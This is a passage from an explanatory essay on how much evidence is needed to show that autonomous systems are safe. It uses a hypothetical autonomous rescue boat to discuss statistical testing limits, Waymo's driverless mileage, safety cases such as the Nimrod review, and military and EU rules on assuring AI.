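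Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In an experiment they cite, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after the removal of 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. The reliability expected from this depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates. Engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which would take about as long as testing a single program to the same standard. The boat has a similar problem when its detector and operator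 miss the same swimmers.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion after also considering other evidence, including good engineering practice. They found that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but often still several orders of magnitude short of what critical systems require. Society can then decide not to use the system, to use it with limited confidence, or to accept a weaker requirement. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

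*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) says that readers wrongly took earlier work to set a fixed limit on what can be validated, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Fast computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers must then trust the simulator and the program that judges the results. For example, if every simulated swimmer floats face up, even a billion simulated hours won't show how the system handles people who float face down.

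Littlewood and Strigini argue that uncertainty about design faults exists whether or not anyone gives it a number. They therefore disagree with some engineers who object to putting probabilities on these faults, and with others who would certify systems without showing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure because showing it is impossible. Their argument seems right, since someone who approves the boat without a number still accepts some risk to the swimmer.

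### 271 million miles without a driver

Self-driving cars are the largest real example of counting failures. In their 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show before release that such cars were safe, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites the report's figure that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

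By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Fleets have grown much faster than the old estimate assumed. But Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying the public, so they aren't evidence of what a company can show before release. Waymo also updated its software while it was accumulating them, as it did after the tow-truck collisions in Phoenix. Clubic adds that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report separately on fatal crashes.

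The evidence is much better for less severe accidents, which happen more often. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, independently found 81% fewer over 50 million miles. In Austin, however, the cars had 4% more crashes of all kinds than human drivers. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that the company's comparison leaves out motorways and that it rarely snows where the cars drive. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such totals can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases.

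### What the formula assumes

The formula requires four conditions, all doubtful for the boat: a constant failure rate, independent trials, the same mix of situations in testing as in real use, and someone who notices every failure.

Frames from the same test may not be independent trials. At ten frames a second, the boat's detector processes 3,000 frames in five minutes, but if they all show the same swimmer from nearly the same angle, they are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

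Failures can also be hard to recognise. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that allows a car's next manoeuvre or steps in. The monitor has clearly failed if it allows a manoeuvre that ends in a collision, but if it makes the car brake and nothing happens, the outcome doesn't show whether the braking was necessary. Engineers then have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

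The record should also show what kind of failure occurred. In a hypothetical log by Salako and Muhammad, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", an assessor could not tell this case from one in which all four were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it cautiously.

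### When the software or the season changes

An update largely restarts the count of approaches. If a fleet makes 250 approaches a month and receives a new model every month, no version ever completes more than 250. Even if none of them fails, that is only enough to show that fewer than 1.2% of approaches fail, however many years the fleet has been running.

Ignoring all the old evidence is too strict if little has changed, but counting all of it is too generous. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate partial credit for a self-driving car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The assessors begin 80% confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios in either season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. They want to show that it fails in no more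 than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, they can be at least 84.4% confident of this. If the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, they can be about 89.9% confident. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence about as much as 120 summer ones would, and further winter scenarios raise it by less and less.

The calculation depends on having a good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. There is no such reason when a boat moves from summer to winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also assume that the software stays the same and leave updates to future work.

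According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), changing a learned component also changes the failures that the safety software must handle. Engineers can retrain a planner without repeating the proof of a Simplex monitor, but the monitor's past success rate may no longer apply. If the old planner went too fast in open water and the new one turns too sharply beside a swimmer, a monitor that checks only the distance ahead of the bow will catch fewer mistakes than before.

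### Evidence from before the test

So far, the calculation has ignored what engineers know about how they built the boat. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for specialists, a researcher writes that nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much testing adds to the confidence people already have. The researcher still finds the simple formula useful because it shows how much the tests could prove if nothing ever changed. Many claims of great safety are too optimistic even by that generous standard.

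Suppose the hazard analysis, code checks and model tests have made the engineers 80% confident that the rescue boat fails in no more than 1 approach in 10,000. For the other 20%, they assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, the limit they want to rule out. (A worse boat would be easier to detect.) After n approaches without a failure, their confidence that the boat is the good one is at least

0.8 e^(−n/10,000) / (0.8 e^(−n/10,000) + 0.2 e^(−n/1,000))

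This reaches 95% after about 1,730 approaches instead of 3,000. But engineers who start 95% confident don't need any test, so somebody else should check where the starting figure came from.

### A safety case for the rescue boat

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing a system is safe so that others can check them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to write one using claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a fact people can trust, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

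Armed forces already rely on arguments when testing can't show whether a system is safe. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of systems containing explosives or other energetic materials. The US military fields them after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, although nobody could run enough tests to confirm such a figure.

For the rescue boat, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 approach in 1,000 ends with the boat hitting someone at more than 1 metre per second, provided it is in open water with waves up to 1.5 metres and a trained operator is on duty. The engineers also have to explain why that rate is acceptable, for example by comparing it with the danger of sending a helicopter crew. A complete case would include a similar claim about swimmers the boat fails to rescue.

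Five smaller claims support the main one:

- Design: if every part meets its specification, the boat won't hit anyone that hard. The evidence is an STPA by people from outside the design team, a requirement for each unsafe command they found, and sea trials in which observers look for dangers that the pass criteria don't mention.
- Implementation: the software on this boat computes what the design and the trained model call for. The evidence includes tests written from the requirements, a frame-by-frame comparison of the trained and deployed models, and a measurement of the boat's actual braking rate.
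- Model training: the detector finds 99% of swimmers by 90 metres in every group, including those who float face down at night. The evidence is a verification set that its developers have never seen, with a separate result for each group.
- Operator training: the people on duty can do every task the design gives them in the time available. The evidence is how they respond to unannounced failures in a simulator, both after the course and months later.
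- Interaction: the first four claims remain true when the boat, the operator and the helicopter crew work together. The evidence is 3,000 approaches to floating dummies by the whole team, with no hard impact. Four boats making ten approaches a day each would need 75 days. The team also does separate runs with deliberate faults, which don't count towards the 3,000 because faults are much rarer in real use.

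Suppose the verification set shows that the detector finds 99% of swimmers in clear weather but only 92% in fog. The engineers exclude fog from the operating conditions, which makes the claim about the model true again. But somebody now has to keep the boat in port when fog is forecast and recall it if fog appears unexpectedly, and these tasks need their own training and tests. The designers also have to decide what happens to a swimmer when the boat turns back. Without a written argument, a team could easily exclude fog and overlook the extra work this creates.

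Doubts about the individual claims also add up, so reviewers who are 95% confident in each of the five may be only 75% confident that all five are true. The 3,000 approaches help because a team that completes them has partly independent evidence for the main claim, even if the hazard analysis contains a mistake. This evidence is not fully independent of the rest of the case if, for example, both the detector's verification set and the sea trial use dummies that are easier to see than people. Reviewers should look especially hard for assumptions like this that several parts of the case depend on.

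The table summarises what this kind of evidence can settle for any mission.

| Source of error | Question | Best evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Would someone get hurt if everything worked as specified? | Hazard analysis, and realistic trials while the design can still change | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Implementation | Does this machine compute what the design and the trained model call for? | Tests from requirements, proofs, comparison of the trained and deployed models | Rare timing faults, settings that someone changes later |
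| Model training | Is the learned function right for every group of inputs it should handle? | Separate verification data with results for each group | Groups missing from all the data |
| Operator training | Can the people on duty do what the design assumes? | Unannounced failures in a simulator, repeated months later | Real emergencies that differ from the exercises |
| Interaction | Do people and machines catch each other's failures, or share them? | Joint exercises, and tests of operators on real machine failures | Rare combinations, and new ones after each update |

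Running the same test for longer would do little about most of these doubts.

### Safety cases for AI, and the risk of persuasion

Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on engineers specifying a system's behaviour in advance. Developers of large AI models discover some of the models' capabilities only after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so an assessor may have to argue that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. An outside supplier may also change the model after the assessment. If the rescue boat's planner used a supplier's language model over the internet, such a change could invalidate the safety case without the boat's owner knowing.

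They respond with a set of reusable templates, including one kind for updates and another for comparisons with an existing system. They also propose that regulators or accredited outsiders check the finished cases and store them in a registry, so that oversight bodies can trace changes over time. Their case study is a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, so it doesn't show how well the templates work when a mistake can kill somebody within seconds.

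The main criticism of safety cases is that people write them to persuade. Nancy Leveson has argued that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence.

This happened with the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In 2006, a fire brought one down in Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that it was full of errors and that its writers had left more than 40% of the hazards open. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

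Defenders of safety cases reply that better arguments would fix the problem. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and call them "risk cases". Salako and Muhammad mention Assurance 2.0, an approach that requires writers to explicitly address "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false. For the boat, one defeater would be that the dummies are brighter than real swimmers.

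A checklist of good practices, the usual alternative, also relies on an argument but leaves it unstated. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends practices according to how critical the software is. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that its users still didn't agree on what following those practices showed about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

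The defenders' reply is convincing only if reviewers are independent and have enough time to find mistakes. An organisation could test how well reviewers find mistakes by secretly planting ten flaws in a draft safety case, such as a test result from an older version of the software. If the reviewers find only two, their approval is weak evidence that the safety case is sound.

### Starting where a failure can't kill

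Engineers don't have to collect all the evidence before first use if they can limit the harm at the start. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer expands the use of a self-driving car in stages and decides how much more risk to take based on its safe operation so far.

Trials of the rescue boat could begin with dummies. After 300 approaches without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. They might then allow 20 approaches to volunteers, with the speed limited to 1 metre per second and the propeller enclosed. If the failure rate is below 1%, they would expect fewer than 0.2 failures in those 20 approaches, and a bump at that speed would probably not injure anyone seriously. Faster approaches would require more evidence, because the operator has much less time at high speed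 and the evidence from slow approaches only partly carries over.

The safety case has to remain valid after the boat enters service. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls for developers to collect field data and use it to find out when the argument needs updating. If the case relies on the detector finding 99% of swimmers and the fleet's records show 96%, the owner should restrict the boats immediately. Records alone may overstate the detection rate, since nobody logs a swimmer whom both the boat and its operator missed.

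### What authorities require

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012, amended 2023), requires projects to identify hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risk and have an official accept any that remains. The greater the risk, the more senior the official must be. According to the standard, the probability of software failure is hard to determine and can't come from historical data. It therefore rates software by how bad the outcome could be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill someone before anybody has time to intervene needs the most thorough analysis and testing. The boat's braking software would probably fall into this group.

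The January 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not to unarmed platforms. It wouldn't cover a Corsair that picks up two soldiers, but it could cover one that carries a warhead and chooses its own target. It calls for realistic tests, including tests against opponents who adapt, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Changes to a weapon after its operational tests require new testing. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

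The Pentagon now has fewer people to oversee such tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cut mainly reduces independent scrutiny. This makes it harder to catch a safety argument whose writers are too confident in it.

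The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. The policy covers AI throughout its life, including AI in robots, and makes named senior officers responsible for its proper use. Separate British defence standards have long required safety cases, so a British defence project would already have a document for evidence about a learned component.

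The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could cover a coastguard's rescue boat but not a navy's identical one. How strictly the Act treats the civilian boat depends partly on other product laws. The duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, will include risk management, suitable data, event logs, and human oversight that takes account of automation bias. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. The Act sets no limit on how many swimmers a detector may miss, so manufacturers and assessors would still have to agree on one.

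### Do current methods fall short for human-machine teams?

*Beyond Human Error*, an undated project summary from CRUSER, a robotics consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, claims that current assurance methods, such as MIL-STD-882E, aren't good enough for human-machine teams with advanced autonomy. It also claims that no method links the properties people want from a whole system to precise software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for human-machine teams. Since the summary also describes opportunities for continued support of the project, its writers had an interest in finding gaps in current methods.

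The second claim is too strong. STPA produces requirements for each part of the team, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved properties of a pilot and a software copilot together. But their copilot didn't learn, and they assumed a pilot who answers every alert on time. Nobody has yet proved such properties for a team with a camera-based detector and an operator who sometimes looks away.

MIL-STD-882E covers whether a person has time to intervene, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how often that person will succeed, or how often people and machines miss the same danger. Directive 3000.09 requires operators to understand a weapon, JSP 936 assigns responsibility, and the AI Act addresses automation bias. None of these documents sets a required success rate for the human-machine team as a whole or specifies how much evidence is enough after an update.

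CRUSER hopes its work will improve the successor standard MIL-STD-882F and the guidance for approvals under Directive 3000.09. Its complaint about the lack of methods has support outside the Navy, since *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. For now, a project can use the existing texts for hazard analysis and accountability, but it has to add its own tests of the whole team and justify its own limit on failures.
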